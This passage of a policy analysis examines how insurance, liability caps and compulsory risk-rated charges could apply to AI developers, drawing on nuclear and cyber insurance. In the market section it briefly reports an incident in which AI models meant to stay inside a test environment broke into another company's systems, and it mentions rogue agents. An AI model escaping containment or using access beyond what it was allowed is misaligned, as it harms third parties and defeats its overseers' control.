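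Claims Journal attributes INPO's success to chief executives' involvement and harsh, private peer reviews, and plays down federal authority and fines. Federal authority may have mattered more than this suggests, since some executives lost their jobs after INPO went to the NRC. Either way, these pressures seem far more likely to have changed how companies ran their plants than a premium adjustment of a few hundred thousand dollars. The case for nuclear insurance as a safety measure depends mostly on inspection and the threat of losing cover.

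### The liability cap as a subsidy

Critics of Price-Anderson object that it protects owners from the cost of the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan has caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. Owners don't have to insure anything beyond the two layers, so nuclear power looks cheaper than it is.

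The size of the subsidy depends on a probability that nobody knows. If a given reactor had a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of a $100 billion accident, the uninsured part would be worth about $840,000 a year to its owner. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, it would be worth $8.4 million a year, several times what the owner pays for the first layer. Economists also disagree about what to count, and Horst, in *The Economics of Nuclear Power*, aims to correct how earlier work defined and measured the subsidy.

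Supporters reply that victims get a guaranteed source of money, probably faster than through ordinary lawsuits. After a severe release, owners must give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless. Trout adds that companies can be judgment-proof even without a cap. If the cap is well above a company's assets and insurance is compulsory, victims are better off than under unlimited liability.

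This seems right about compensation but much weaker on safety. Suppose a utility with $5 billion of assets causes $15 billion of damage. Without Price-Anderson, it would lose everything and victims would get $5 billion. With Price-Anderson, victims get the full $15 billion, but the utility contributes only about $153 million per reactor on top of its ordinary premium. The scheme leaves the utility with much less to lose from harming the public, although it could still lose the plant. Inspectors and peers have to make up for the missing incentive.

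### Where AI differs from nuclear power

An equal charge after an accident would work somewhat better with fewer payers. If five developers shared a loss equally, each would bear a fifth of the harm it caused, compared with about 1% for a reactor. Each would also find it easier to watch four competitors than 94. But to raise the same $15 billion, each developer would have to pay $3 billion, possibly just as an AI disaster was driving away its customers and investors. A government could demand collateral in advance, as NEIL does from members with weak credit, though this would be hard on smaller developers.

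Peer inspection would be more awkward for AI developers than for nuclear operators. Nuclear operators lose little by showing one another how they run their plants, since they use similar equipment and an improvement at one rarely takes customers from another. AI developers compete directly, and much of what an inspector needs to see is what they most want to keep from rivals. A developer might also win customers after a rival's accident, if the public blamed only the rival. An AI equivalent of INPO would probably need independent inspectors instead of staff borrowed from competitors, and would lose some of the expertise that makes peer review useful.

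Reactors are also much easier to rate than AI models. Every commercial reactor in the United States belongs to one of two basic types, so a fault at one plant is often a useful warning for others. A plant also changes slowly, so an inspection can remain informative for years, whereas AI developers replace their models within months. ANI's most important rating factors, size and location, have no good equivalents for a model that people can use anywhere and that could cause harm anywhere.

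Nuclear insurance has also always worked alongside a regulator that can refuse a licence or close a plant, and Trout doesn't suggest that AI insurance could replace regulation. A government shouldn't assume that private insurers will take on much more risk once they have experience. ANI's first policies in 1957 had a limit of $60 million, about $546 million in 2019 dollars. By 2019, after six decades without a claim that reached the limit, ANI was offering a limit of $450 million.

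## The present AI insurance market and the argument from cyber insurance

American reactor owners must buy $500 million of liability cover, and a pool of insurers exists to sell it. AI developers have no such requirement or pool. They buy what cover they can from ordinary insurers and a few specialists, and the total falls far short of what they might one day owe.

### What a developer can buy in late 2026

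The largest developers hold the usual corporate policies. General liability insurance might pay if a physical product containing a developer's model injured someone, according to Trout. A few cyber policies might pay if a badly built agent worsened a data breach. In 2025 brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most of the AI losses that had occurred by then. But these policies almost always exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which leaves several of the AI disasters people fear most uncovered.

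Policies written before AI agents existed can have less obvious gaps. In July 2026, OpenAI models meant to stay inside a test environment broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CSIS reports that a review of the incident, with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs, advised them to check how their insurance policies define a "user". If the definition covers only employees and contractors, the insurer may owe nothing for damage caused by a rogue agent.

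The amounts of cover are also small. CSIS cites a Financial Times report from October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic has agreed to settle a single copyright case for five times that, $1.5 billion, which it is paying from its own funds. According to Hindustan Times, George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told reporters that the biggest developers would happily buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". His company gains from talk of unmet demand, but senior people at Aon and Marsh, the brokers who arrange cover for large companies, also say that insurers offer too little. Marsh's Nick Studer thinks this is changing, however.

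A few specialists sell cover written for AI. Munich Re insures against errors by AI models for up to $50 million. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) also offers up to $50 million per customer, and Armilla up to $25 million. Testudo, which started selling in January 2026, covers lawsuits over a company's use of generative AI. A $50 million payout would have covered only about 3% of Anthropic's settlement. These products are much better suited to businesses that use AI than to the developers of the largest models. Developers who buy them do so partly to show investors and regulators that an outsider has examined the risk.

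In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found that insurers specialise. Munich Re focuses on models whose performance deteriorates, Armilla on false outputs and wider liability, and Coalition on deepfake fraud. Much of their evidence comes from insurers' public statements about their own products. They warn that the contracts may cover less than these statements suggest, so the market may well be smaller than it looks.

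### Exclusions in the standard forms

Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers carry is in policies that don't mention AI, which the industry calls silent cover. Silent cover is in effect a flat charge, because a firm that runs thousands of AI agents may pay nothing extra for its AI risk, the same as a firm that runs none.

Insurers are starting to take this cover away. Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes the standard wording that most American commercial insurers use, published optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. AI Central's *The coverage gap* describes the two main ones. Form CG 40 47 excludes claims for both physical injury and "advertising injury", which includes defamation and some copyright claims. Form CG 40 48 excludes only advertising injury claims. If a shop's chatbot gave a customer instructions for installing a heater that led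 to burns, and also falsely accused a rival shop of fraud, the insurer would pay for neither under the first form but might still pay for the burns under the second.

Some insurers want to go further. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which would let it refuse a claim merely because the person suing alleged that AI was involved. More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS, and state regulators have reportedly approved over 80% of such requests. A filing only gives an insurer the option to exclude AI claims, and AIG has said it has no plans to use its exclusion. In October Marsh wrote to leading insurers that it would advise clients to look elsewhere if those insurers imposed AI exclusions. Verisk is considering another exclusion for AI agents.

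An exclusion means the customer has no premium to lower by being careful, but it also ends the moral hazard, because a developer that can pay for its accidents would again bear the whole loss. Exclusions do more harm among small businesses that use AI, where victims may find neither an insurer nor a solvent company to pay them.

### How specialists set their prices

Before setting a premium, specialist insurers often run an AI system through simulated tasks to see how often it goes wrong. With Munich Re's product, for example, the insurer and the customer agree on a target, such as a maximum error rate, and the insurer pays if the model does worse in use.

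Suppose a bank's screening tool handles 20,000 applications a year, and the policy pays $5,000 for every error above a rate of 2%. The tool makes errors in 1% of tests, but the insurer thinks there is a 5% chance that changes in the applicants will push the rate to 3%. That would mean 200 errors above the 2% threshold and a payout of $1 million, so the expected payout is $50,000 a year. If the bank retrains its tool more often and cuts that chance to 2%, the expected payout falls to $20,000. The insurer can pass on the saving with some confidence because it tests almost the same thing that it insures.

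A policy covering any lawsuit against a developer is much harder to price this way, since no test produces a realistic sample of lawsuits. Insurers may also be unable to test the most capable models, because developers restrict access to them. CSIS quotes the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re as concluding that insurers have to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

Public accounts of these products describe what they cover and how insurers test the systems, but not how much a safer customer saves. The closest evidence on discounts comes from cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking, data theft and similar events. Cyber insurers have spent more than 20 years trying to price the risks of a fast-changing technology.

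### Why cyber insurance disappointed its supporters

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. The government expected insurers to learn from claims which precautions worked, offer discounts for those precautions, and update their requirements every year, much faster than a regulator could. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that the market grew but insurers mostly didn't do these things. Insurers helped companies pay for attacks but did little to prevent them. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI liability insurers to do the same.

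They first blame poor data. American companies had to disclose breaches of personal information, but they could usually keep ransomware and espionage secret, and they did so because they feared lawsuits and embarrassment. Attackers also kept changing their methods, so past claims were a poor predictor of future ones. Insurers did not foresee the surge in ransomware attacks in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums in response.

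Insurers also struggled to tell a secure company from an insecure one. Most relied on long questionnaires. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, even if it had forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. A technical inspection would catch this, but Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, point out that brokers and customers wanted a simple application process. An insurer that insisted on a proper inspection could lose the business to one that didn't. So most insurers priced by revenue and industry, and a company that spent more on security saved little or nothing on its premium.

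*Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) assumes that a typical data breach at an information firm costs $170,000 and has a yearly probability of about 1.5%, which gives an expected loss of $2,550 a year. If an inspection cost $10,000, inspecting every customer every year would cost about four times as much as the expected losses. Inspecting only customers that made a claim would cost an average of $150 per customer, so the insurer could grant discounts based on customers' answers and check those answers only after a claim. The paper models this strategy using insurers' price filings in California. Some of those filings varied the price with security controls, so Schwarcz and Wolff are describing the usual practice, not every policy.

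This part of their argument is much stronger for the thousands of ordinary businesses that use AI than for the largest AI developers, whose premiums would easily justify an inspection.

Insurers also often didn't know which precautions to reward. They might have learned this from their own claims, but the lawyers they supplied after an attack sometimes didn't want investigators to record which safeguards had been in place, in case victims' lawyers obtained the report. Trout, who disagrees with Schwarcz and Wolff about much else, accepts that this happened and adds that lawyers sometimes stopped investigators from sharing findings with the company that had been attacked. This secrecy lowered the insurer's legal bill but kept the company from learning from the investigation. Trout would require disclosure and impose strict liability for catastrophes, so that there is less to gain by hiding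 the evidence.

Schwarcz and Wolff think AI risk will be even harder for insurers to manage than cyber risk. Companies have strong reasons to hide AI failures. If a criminal uses AI to write malicious software, the victim and its insurer may never learn that AI was involved. Experts also agree on little about how to make AI safer beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing. The exceptions to this pessimism are AI products that fail often and visibly, such as driverless cars, and narrow performance guarantees like Munich Re's.

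Trout, whose employer AIUC sells AI insurance, replies that every new risk lacks a loss record, and that AI systems are cheaper to test than nuclear plants. The point about testing is fair for routine errors but much weaker for catastrophes.

### Whether cyber insurers now reward security

Trout also argues that cyber insurers have started to solve their information problem. They now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, and they get data from the cloud companies that host those systems. If Trout is right, Schwarcz and Wolff may be describing an immature market.

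The best test is a 2025 study by Dingchen Ning, an economist at the University of St. Gallen, summarised in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026). Ning used 2019 to 2022 records from one of the largest American brokers. Security companies already sold scores based on outside scans, and other research had found that such scores help to predict attacks. But the scores made no meaningful difference to what companies paid for insurance. Insurers relied more on what applicants said about themselves when deciding whom to cover. They controlled their risk mainly by limiting how much cover they sold, especially to large companies.

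The detailed analysis of who got cover uses data only from 2021 and 2022, when insurers were still recovering from the ransomware surge, and they may have improved since. But Pain and Romanosky wrote in March 2026 that insurers still struggle to separate customers by risk. The Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurance companies, published Pain and Romanosky's report, so the criticism does not come from opponents of the industry.

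Even when an insurer offers a discount, it may be too small to matter. Pain and Romanosky give the example of a company that could save $10,000 on a policy with a $100,000 limit by investing $100,000 in security. The savings would take ten years to cover the investment.

Many insurers offer free help with preventing attacks, but some customers refuse it because they worry that what the insurer learns will raise their premium. A charge that depends on risk can therefore make the risk harder to see, much as it can lead employers to hide injuries.

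On discounts, then, Schwarcz and Wolff seem to be right.

### Whether conditions of cover work better

Instead of offering a discount for a particular safeguard, an insurer can refuse to sell a policy until the customer installs it. Suppose a security system costs $100,000 and would lower a company's premium by $10,000. The discount alone would not persuade the company to buy the system. But if no insurer will cover the company without it, and the company's biggest client deals only with insured suppliers, the company will probably buy it, because being insured can be worth far more than any reduction in the premium.

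Trout points out that cyber insurers now agree on requiring multi-factor authentication and software that detects attacks on individual computers. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' nervousness in the 2010s with making such measures standard. Multi-factor authentication could have prevented four of the six American data breaches in 2024 that each affected at least 100 million people, according to figures that Pain and Romanosky cite.

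Surveys suggest that companies respond to these demands. In a survey by Delinea, 96% of companies had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them. In another by Sophos, 76% had invested in their defences to apply for cover. But Delinea and Sophos sell security products, so they benefit if companies believe insurers require more security. Some companies may also have planned the purchases anyway. Neither survey shows that companies suffered fewer attacks.

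Allianz Commercial's claims data look more promising. In the first half of 2025, the severity of its cyber claims fell by 50% and the frequency of large claims fell by 30%, according to Carrier Management (2025). Allianz credits larger companies' improved ability to detect and respond to attacks. But the total number of claims was about the same as a year earlier, at around 300. Attackers were turning to smaller companies with weaker defences, so some of the improvement at large companies may reflect harm that moved to smaller ones. Six months of figures from one insurer also can't separate the effect of its policy conditions from that of other changes.

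*Digital Adoption and Cyber Security* (2025), a study of Canadian businesses, comes closer to the right comparison. Businesses with cyber insurance were about 4 percentage points less likely to have had an incident, after controlling for many other differences. The result is significant only at the 10% level, so chance could fairly easily explain it, and the study doesn't claim that insurance was the cause.

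Selection could bias the comparison either way. Ning found that riskier companies were more likely to buy cover, which would make insurance look less useful than it is. Insurers also turn away applicants with poor answers on their questionnaires, which would make it look more useful. None of the individual protective technologies examined in the Canadian study clearly predicted fewer incidents, which also weakens the case for insurers' conditions. It seems likely that these conditions got companies to buy more security, and plausible but unproven that this reduced harm.

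AI insurers already set some conditions. Beazley's underwriters ask how a company governs its use of AI before they offer cover, and QBE covers fines under the EU's AI Act only if the customer can show that it follows the Act's governance rules. Schwarcz and Wolff worry that such requirements will be symbolic, designed to look good in court. That seems a real danger for governance rules, which a company can satisfy on paper, but less of a danger for requirements that an inspector can test, such as a working way to shut an agent down.

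Insurers' conditions would work on the largest developers only if outside cover were compulsory. They could influence a large developer that has little cover, because losing it might also mean losing customers. Trout notes that general liability and cyber policies are practically a prerequisite for selling to big companies. But those customers ask for ordinary policies, not cover against AI catastrophes, and they have few other suppliers. CSIS reports that even large companies accept contract terms from the leading developers that they would refuse from anyone else. A developer could also replace a demanding insurer with a captive.

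### Crude prices and healthy totals

Trout next argues that pricing by size still discourages risky activity, even if it doesn't encourage care. There is little evidence on whether cyber premiums ever did this, for instance by getting companies to store less customer data. At present, the effect on a leading AI developer would be too small to make it cancel a model. Trout assumes elsewhere that premiums across American property and liability insurance average 2% to 3% of the cover. At 3%, a $50 million policy would cost $1.5 million a year, or 0.005% of revenue for a developer earning $30 billion.

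Trout's last defence is that insurers priced cyber risk well in total, despite knowing little about each customer. The evidence is their loss ratio, which is claims paid divided by premiums earned. Trout puts the usual target at 40% to 60%. In 2017 the American cyber insurance industry's ratio was only 32.4%, even though the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks together caused about $3 billion of insured losses that year. The ratio rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, then fell after insurers raised their prices.

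The evidence for this is decent but not as strong as the 2017 figure suggests. Leung and colleagues trace the idea of "silent cyber" to the NotPetya attack, which caused losses on policies not written with cyberattacks in mind. Those losses don't appear in the cyber line's ratio. Cyber insurers also exclude many catastrophes and cap what they pay for others, so they were pricing only part of the risk. They were badly surprised in 2020 and 2021. Trout blames the pandemic, which sent employees home to less secure computers, while Schwarcz and Wolff blame insurers' failure to understand ransomware, though both explanations could be true.

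A healthy loss ratio also can't show whether prices rewarded security. Suppose an insurer has two customers with expected losses of $20,000 and $80,000 a year. If it charges each $100,000, it expects a loss ratio of 50%. If it charges them $40,000 and $160,000, the expected ratio is still 50%, but only the second set of prices gives the customers a reason to be careful. Trout acknowledges that loss ratios are weak evidence of how accurately insurers price each policyholder, and Schwarcz and Wolff's complaint was about that accuracy.

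Cyber insurers could also survive a year or two of underpricing, because they could raise prices at the next renewal. Raising prices later doesn't help an insurer whose first big claim is larger than its capital.

### Regulation in place of insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that governments should regulate AI developers directly, starting with duties to report incidents and carry out tests and audits. They want to avoid losing another decade, as the United States did when it waited for insurers to collect data on cyberattacks. Congress passed a broad reporting law only in 2022, 20 years after California's first law on data breaches.

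A regulator would have some of the same difficulties, as they admit. Like an insurer, it wouldn't know which safeguards work best. But it can compel a developer to hand over information, and it has no customers to lose to a less strict competitor. Those advantages address two of the main reasons cyber insurance failed.

CSIS draws a different lesson from the same history, arguing that cyber insurers lacked reliable inspections, shared data and common standards. It says governments could supply all three for AI, partly by licensing independent organisations to check developers' systems. This is a reasonable hope, but cyber insurers had scores that helped to predict attacks and hardly used them to set prices. Better information may be necessary but not sufficient for risk-rated premiums. Both sides want better incident reporting, which would be useful whoever judges the developers.

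### One faulty model, thousands of claims

Even an insurer that could rate every customer's risk perfectly would have to limit its AI cover, because so many customers depend on the same few models. Aon's Kevin Kalinich has said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but could not afford a mistake by one model provider that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once.

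Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses for $10 million each, and each business has a 1% chance a year of a claim for the full amount. The insurer expects to pay $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, it will almost never pay more than $200 million in a year. Now suppose the businesses are divided equally among three AI models, and claims arise only from a fault in a model, which leads to a full claim from every business that uses it. If each model has a 1% chance of a fault each year, the insurer still expects to pay $100 million a year, but in about 3% of years it will owe at least $3.3 billion.

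| | Independent claims | Three shared models |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims a year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Bad year the insurer prepares for | $200 million | $3.3 billion |
| Yearly premium per business | $110,000 | $423,000 |
| Limit it could offer if it can pay only $200 million | $10 million | $600,000 |

The premiums assume that the insurer must hold enough capital to cover the difference between expected claims and claims in the bad year, and that this capital costs it 10% a year. The insurer knows that each business is exactly as risky in the second case as in the first, but in the second it must charge nearly four times as much or cut its limit by 94%. Ning's cyber insurers, who capped their cover instead of adjusting their prices, may have been responding partly to this problem.

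Sources disagree somewhat about how new the risk of many simultaneous losses is. CSIS considers cyber losses more contained, because a breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to others that use the same software. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that a flaw in Windows or Amazon's cloud could hit customers everywhere. The faulty CrowdStrike update that disabled computers around the world in 2024 supports their view. Cyber insurers coped with that event, but insured losses were at most about $1.5 billion, and a fault in a widely used model could easily cost more. Leung and colleagues regard dependence on a few models as the only truly new obstacle to insuring AI.

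Insurers can protect themselves by excluding losses that begin with the model provider, as Trout and colleagues recommend for now. To enforce this exclusion, an insurer has to prove where the fault began, which requires detailed records of what the agent did. A business with an excluded loss would have to recover it from the provider, but OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the fees paid over the previous 12 months. Other leading developers offer similar terms, with an exception for copyright and other intellectual property claims.

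Suppose a hospital pays a developer $200,000 a year, and a fault in the model leads to $5 million of claims from patients. The hospital could recover at most $200,000 from the developer under the contract, and its insurer would pay nothing. Unless the patients sued the developer directly and won, the hospital would bear the other $4.8 million. No insurer would have had a reason to check how carefully the developer built the model, or to charge a lower premium if the developer had built it better.

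## Designs for a compulsory risk-rated charge on AI developers

Insurers sell the largest AI developers very little catastrophe cover, and the developers have little reason to buy more. A government that wanted risk-based prices to influence these developers would therefore have to make the charge compulsory. The main proposals differ in who would set the price and where the money would go.

| Design | Who pays | Who sets the price | Main information | Where the money goes |
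|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe insurance mandate | A few leading developers | A mutual or a pool of insurers | Inspections and models of possible disasters | Claims and prevention, with any surplus returned if the insurer is a mutual |
| State guarantee | Developers above a computing threshold | The government, using a survey | Estimates from experts and developers | Public programmes, including safety research |
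| General liability insurance mandate | Frontier developers | Competing insurers | Computing power, tests and how developers release their models | Claims, costs and insurers' profits |
| Catastrophe bonds | Developers that issue them | Investors, guided by a safety index | Audited safety measures | Investors, or victims after a disaster |
| Risk-weighted permits | Developers training high-stakes models | The permit market and independent evaluators | Computing power and safety evaluations | Audits and other public goods |

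### Two billion dollars of catastrophe cover

Trout would require a few frontier developers to carry at least about $2 billion of liability cover for specific catastrophes. The policies would have to cover risks that insurers normally exclude, such as biological weapons, the failure of critical infrastructure, and failures that spread among AI agents. The requirement would not apply to routine accidents.

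Trout contrasts this with a mandate that covers many companies and many kinds of harm, with limits of only about $100 million. Insurers would compete for that business, exclude catastrophes if the law let them, and mostly wait to learn from claims what to charge. The largest developers would use their own captive insurers, which the narrower mandate would bar, and hardly anyone would study how an AI catastrophe might happen.

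Insurers may not be willing to sell $2 billion of cover. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few might offer a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the limit. Much above $500 million, cover would probably be unavailable. A law that required $2 billion of cover and did nothing else could therefore stop frontier development because developers could not buy the required policy.

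Trout proposes encouraging the developers to form a mutual, while threatening to push insurers into a joint underwriting association, a pool that takes on business no insurer wants alone. A mutual should be cheaper because it returns surpluses to its members, and it could borrow their engineers to assess risk. The pool would probably charge more and do less to prevent accidents, but it would exist even if the developers failed to cooperate.

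A mutual would still need enough capital to pay claims. If five developers each paid $200 million a year, it would collect $1 billion a year, but a single full claim in the first year would cost $2 billion. Trout and colleagues don't expect ordinary insurers to supply most of the capacity, so the developers would have to put up much of the capital themselves.

The mutual would set each member's price before any losses occurred. Trout would require it to have a high financial strength rating from an outside agency, which should help it resist pressure to charge too little. If the mutual couldn't tell one member's risk from another's, it would have to charge by size and rely on refusing cover to members that lacked certain safeguards.

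Trout also prefers strict liability because of the incentives a negligence rule would give a single insurer for the whole industry. Under negligence, courts often judge a company by what its competitors do, so an insurer that covers them all can reduce its claims by keeping industry standards low, and may oppose research that would raise them.

### A state guarantee priced by a survey

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory government guarantee for disasters too large for any insurer to cover. The government would take on developers' liability for such disasters, and developers would pay a fee for each large training run. The fee would rise with the computing power used, adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

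A government agency would estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be, and a regular survey would estimate how likely it was. The respondents would include independent experts and the developers. To encourage honest answers, the government would pay them using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted.

Suppose the survey asks whether a model trained with a certain amount of computing power has more than a 1% chance of causing a disaster within five years. On average, respondents predict that 25% will say yes, but 40% do. The main part of the score is

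log(actual share ÷ predicted share)

so each person who said yes scores log(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, and each who said no scores log(0.60/0.75), or −0.22. People who hold a view tend to think that others underestimate how common it is, so they expect to score best by giving it honestly. This works only if they also expect most other respondents to be honest.

Developers have a reason to lie, since a lower estimate means a lower fee. Trout would either make the survey payments large enough to outweigh this incentive or ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. In the second case, a developer could still exaggerate the danger to raise its rivals' fees, which is one reason to have a large majority of independent experts. The government would also fine respondents for colluding.

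The scoring method never compares the experts' answers with actual disasters, so experts who answer honestly might still share the same mistake for years. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

It is also unclear how much the fee would reward care. Trout criticises the fees the US government once charged nuclear plants for a similar guarantee, because they were a fixed rate multiplied by the plant's maximum power output. Such a fee could affect the size of the plant an owner built, but nothing else. Trout wants individual fees for AI developers, yet the sample survey question covers only a model's computing power. If the fee depended on that question alone, it would have the same flaw as the nuclear fees. To reward care, the survey would have to cover each developer separately, and the experts would need to know a lot about that developer's safeguards.

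Some of the money would go back to the industry for safety research through a matching scheme called quadratic financing. For each project, the scheme adds up the square roots of the private contributions and squares the sum to set its total funding. For the earlier $150 million project that no single developer would fund, each of the three developers could contribute $16.7 million and the government would add the remaining $100 million. With accurate fees, each developer would then save $100 million.

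The formula provides more matching money when there are more contributors, which makes it easy to abuse. A company that gave $50 million by itself would get no matching money, but it could get $100 million by splitting the same sum among three companies it secretly controlled. To prevent this, the government would have to check who was behind each contribution.

### Compulsory insurance from competing insurers

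Weil would also make frontier developers buy liability insurance, but would let competition set the price. Insurers would lose money on claims if they charged too little and lose customers to rivals if they charged too much. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers can pay claims, but would not have to judge which models are safe.

The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* proposes a minimum requirement that rises with a model's potentially dangerous abilities. This would target the requirement better than basing it on revenue. But developers would then have a reason not to look too hard for those abilities, so someone else would have to run the tests.

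Each policy would cover the developer's whole operations for a year. The insurer would have to reconsider the price when the developer planned a major change, such as a new frontier training run or the publication of a model's weights. This timing could matter as much as the price, because the developer would learn how its plan affects the premium while it could still change the plan. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones.

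Weil and Trout disagree about how many insurers there should be. Weil's argument depends on developers being able to leave an insurer that overcharges them. Trout expects a $2 billion requirement to produce a monopoly, and welcomes this because a monopolist keeps the benefit of its work on prevention. Trout's prediction seems more realistic for catastrophes, given how little cover insurers sell now. Competition could work for smaller limits, which several insurers might be willing to sell.

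Weil doesn't expect premiums to reflect the worst catastrophes, and would use punitive damages after near misses to address some of them. Suppose a developer's practices create a 0.1% chance each year of a $1 trillion catastrophe, or $1 billion a year in expected harm. If they also create a 5% chance each year of a near miss that leads to a lawsuit, punitive damages of $20 billion would make the developer's expected payment equal that harm. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil suggests paying part of such damages into an AI safety fund.

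A developer worth $5 billion could pay only a quarter of that award, so its assets limit punitive damages just as they limit ordinary ones. Insurance might not cover the rest, since some states, including New York and California, don't let insurers pay punitive damages. Trout adds that courts would have to guess how closely each accident was related to a catastrophe, and that developers might consider it safer to invest in good lawyers than in good safeguards.

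In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil concedes that liability has other gaps. Some catastrophes might give no warning, so courts would have no near miss to punish. A developer that advances the frontier may also push its rivals to hurry, and liability can't reasonably make it pay for the accidents they then cause. A risk-rated premium would leave out this harm too, because it is based only on the danger from the developer's own work.

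### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could supply some of the money that insurers won't. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Reti and Weil propose that developers issue catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, and the developer pays them a yearly return, called a coupon. If a disaster specified in the bond happens, some or all of the investors' money goes towards the damage. Otherwise they get it back. Developers could issue the bonds voluntarily, or a government could require them for a licence.

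Reti and Weil estimate the coupon from the share of the money that investors expect to lose each year, E, and a multiple, m, that compensates them for uncertainty:

coupon = E + mE

With E at 2% and m between 4 and 6, the coupon is 10% to 14% a year. Five developers paying $10 million each would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think the market could later reach $3 billion to $5 billion.

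Each developer's coupon would include a surcharge based on a new safety index, which an industry consortium or standards body could build from outside evaluations and audits. The incentive could be strong relative to the amount of cover. For a developer with $100 million of bonds, halving E to 1% would cut the expected payout by $1 million a year. If investors charged the same multiple of the expected payout, the coupon would fall by $5 million to $7 million a year. But if the possible loss was $10 billion, the same improvement would prevent $100 million of expected harm a year, so the developer would save only 5% to 7% of the benefit to society.

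Choosing what triggers a payout is difficult. Court judgments are accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without permission, would release money faster, but the payout might not match the damage. The bonds could also pay out when industry-wide AI losses passed a threshold. This would avoid arguments about who was responsible, but investors in a careful developer's bonds could lose money because of a disaster that a careless rival caused.

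Reti and Weil think that even a failed sale would be useful, because it might show that the risk is higher than developers claim. But it might equally show that investors don't understand the product, or that they don't want an asset likely to lose its value just as AI shares collapse. Trout and colleagues doubt that the bond market could price the risk by itself, because developers know far more than investors do. Someone would still have to inspect the developers and estimate the risk. Bonds also make up only about 0.5% of cyber cover, partly because investors have to put up the full amount in advance and charge a lot for doing so.

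### Permits for computing power

A government could instead limit the total amount of dangerous work and let developers bid for a share of it. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes tradable permits for the computing power used in high-stakes training runs. Independent evaluators would give each developer a risk multiplier, and a developer with weaker safeguards would need more permits for the same run.

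Suppose permits cost $100 million per 10^27 operations, and two developers each plan a run of that size. One has a multiplier of 0.8 and pays $80 million, while the other has a multiplier of 1.5 and pays $150 million. The second could save $70 million by matching the first's safeguards. But the permit price depends on how scarce permits are. If higher demand tripled the price, the same safeguards would save $210 million, even though they prevented no more harm.

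A fixed number of permits also lets developers train more as their multipliers fall. If the regulator issued enough permits for 10^28 operations at a multiplier of 1, developers with a multiplier of 1.5 could run about 6.7 × 10^27 operations in total. If they all improved to 0.8, they could run 12.5 × 10^27. If the multipliers were perfectly accurate, the extra training would cancel out the whole reduction in danger. The regulator would have to keep lowering the cap, as the European Union eventually did for carbon emissions after issuing too many permits at first.

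Christoph would spend the auction revenue on audits, evaluation and safety work in countries that lack them, and would set none of it aside for victims. The developer would remain liable for any harm. Christoph acknowledges that developers might split their training into smaller runs to stay below the threshold.

By contrast, *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes a market in permits for the computing power that companies use to run models for consumers, with training exempt. The market is meant to make AI more efficient. A company would save money by using fewer computing operations, whether or not its model was dangerous, so this is a size-scaled charge.

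### What a discount would be worth

Even a well-designed rating affects decisions only if the saving is large enough. The table assumes that the safest developers get a 40% discount, which is generous given that cyber insurers offer at most about 25% for excellent security. The last column compares the discount with Anthropic's revenue, which was running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026).

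| Cover | Yearly price as a share of the limit | Premium | 40% discount | Discount as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% | $5 million | $2 million | 0.002% |
| $2 billion | 6% | $120 million | $48 million | 0.06% |
| $2 billion | 10% | $200 million | $80 million | 0.1% |

The figures for $2 billion are rough because Trout's range of 6% to 10% applies to limits of a few hundred million dollars. Insurers might want a higher rate for $2 billion, while a mutual might charge less.

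The largest of these discounts is small compared with what developers spend. Anthropic's computing expenses for the first nine months of 2026 rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). That implies a total of about $18.8 billion, or $69 million a day, so an $80 million discount would pay for little more than one day of computing. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year, a rate at which $80 million would last about 16 hours.

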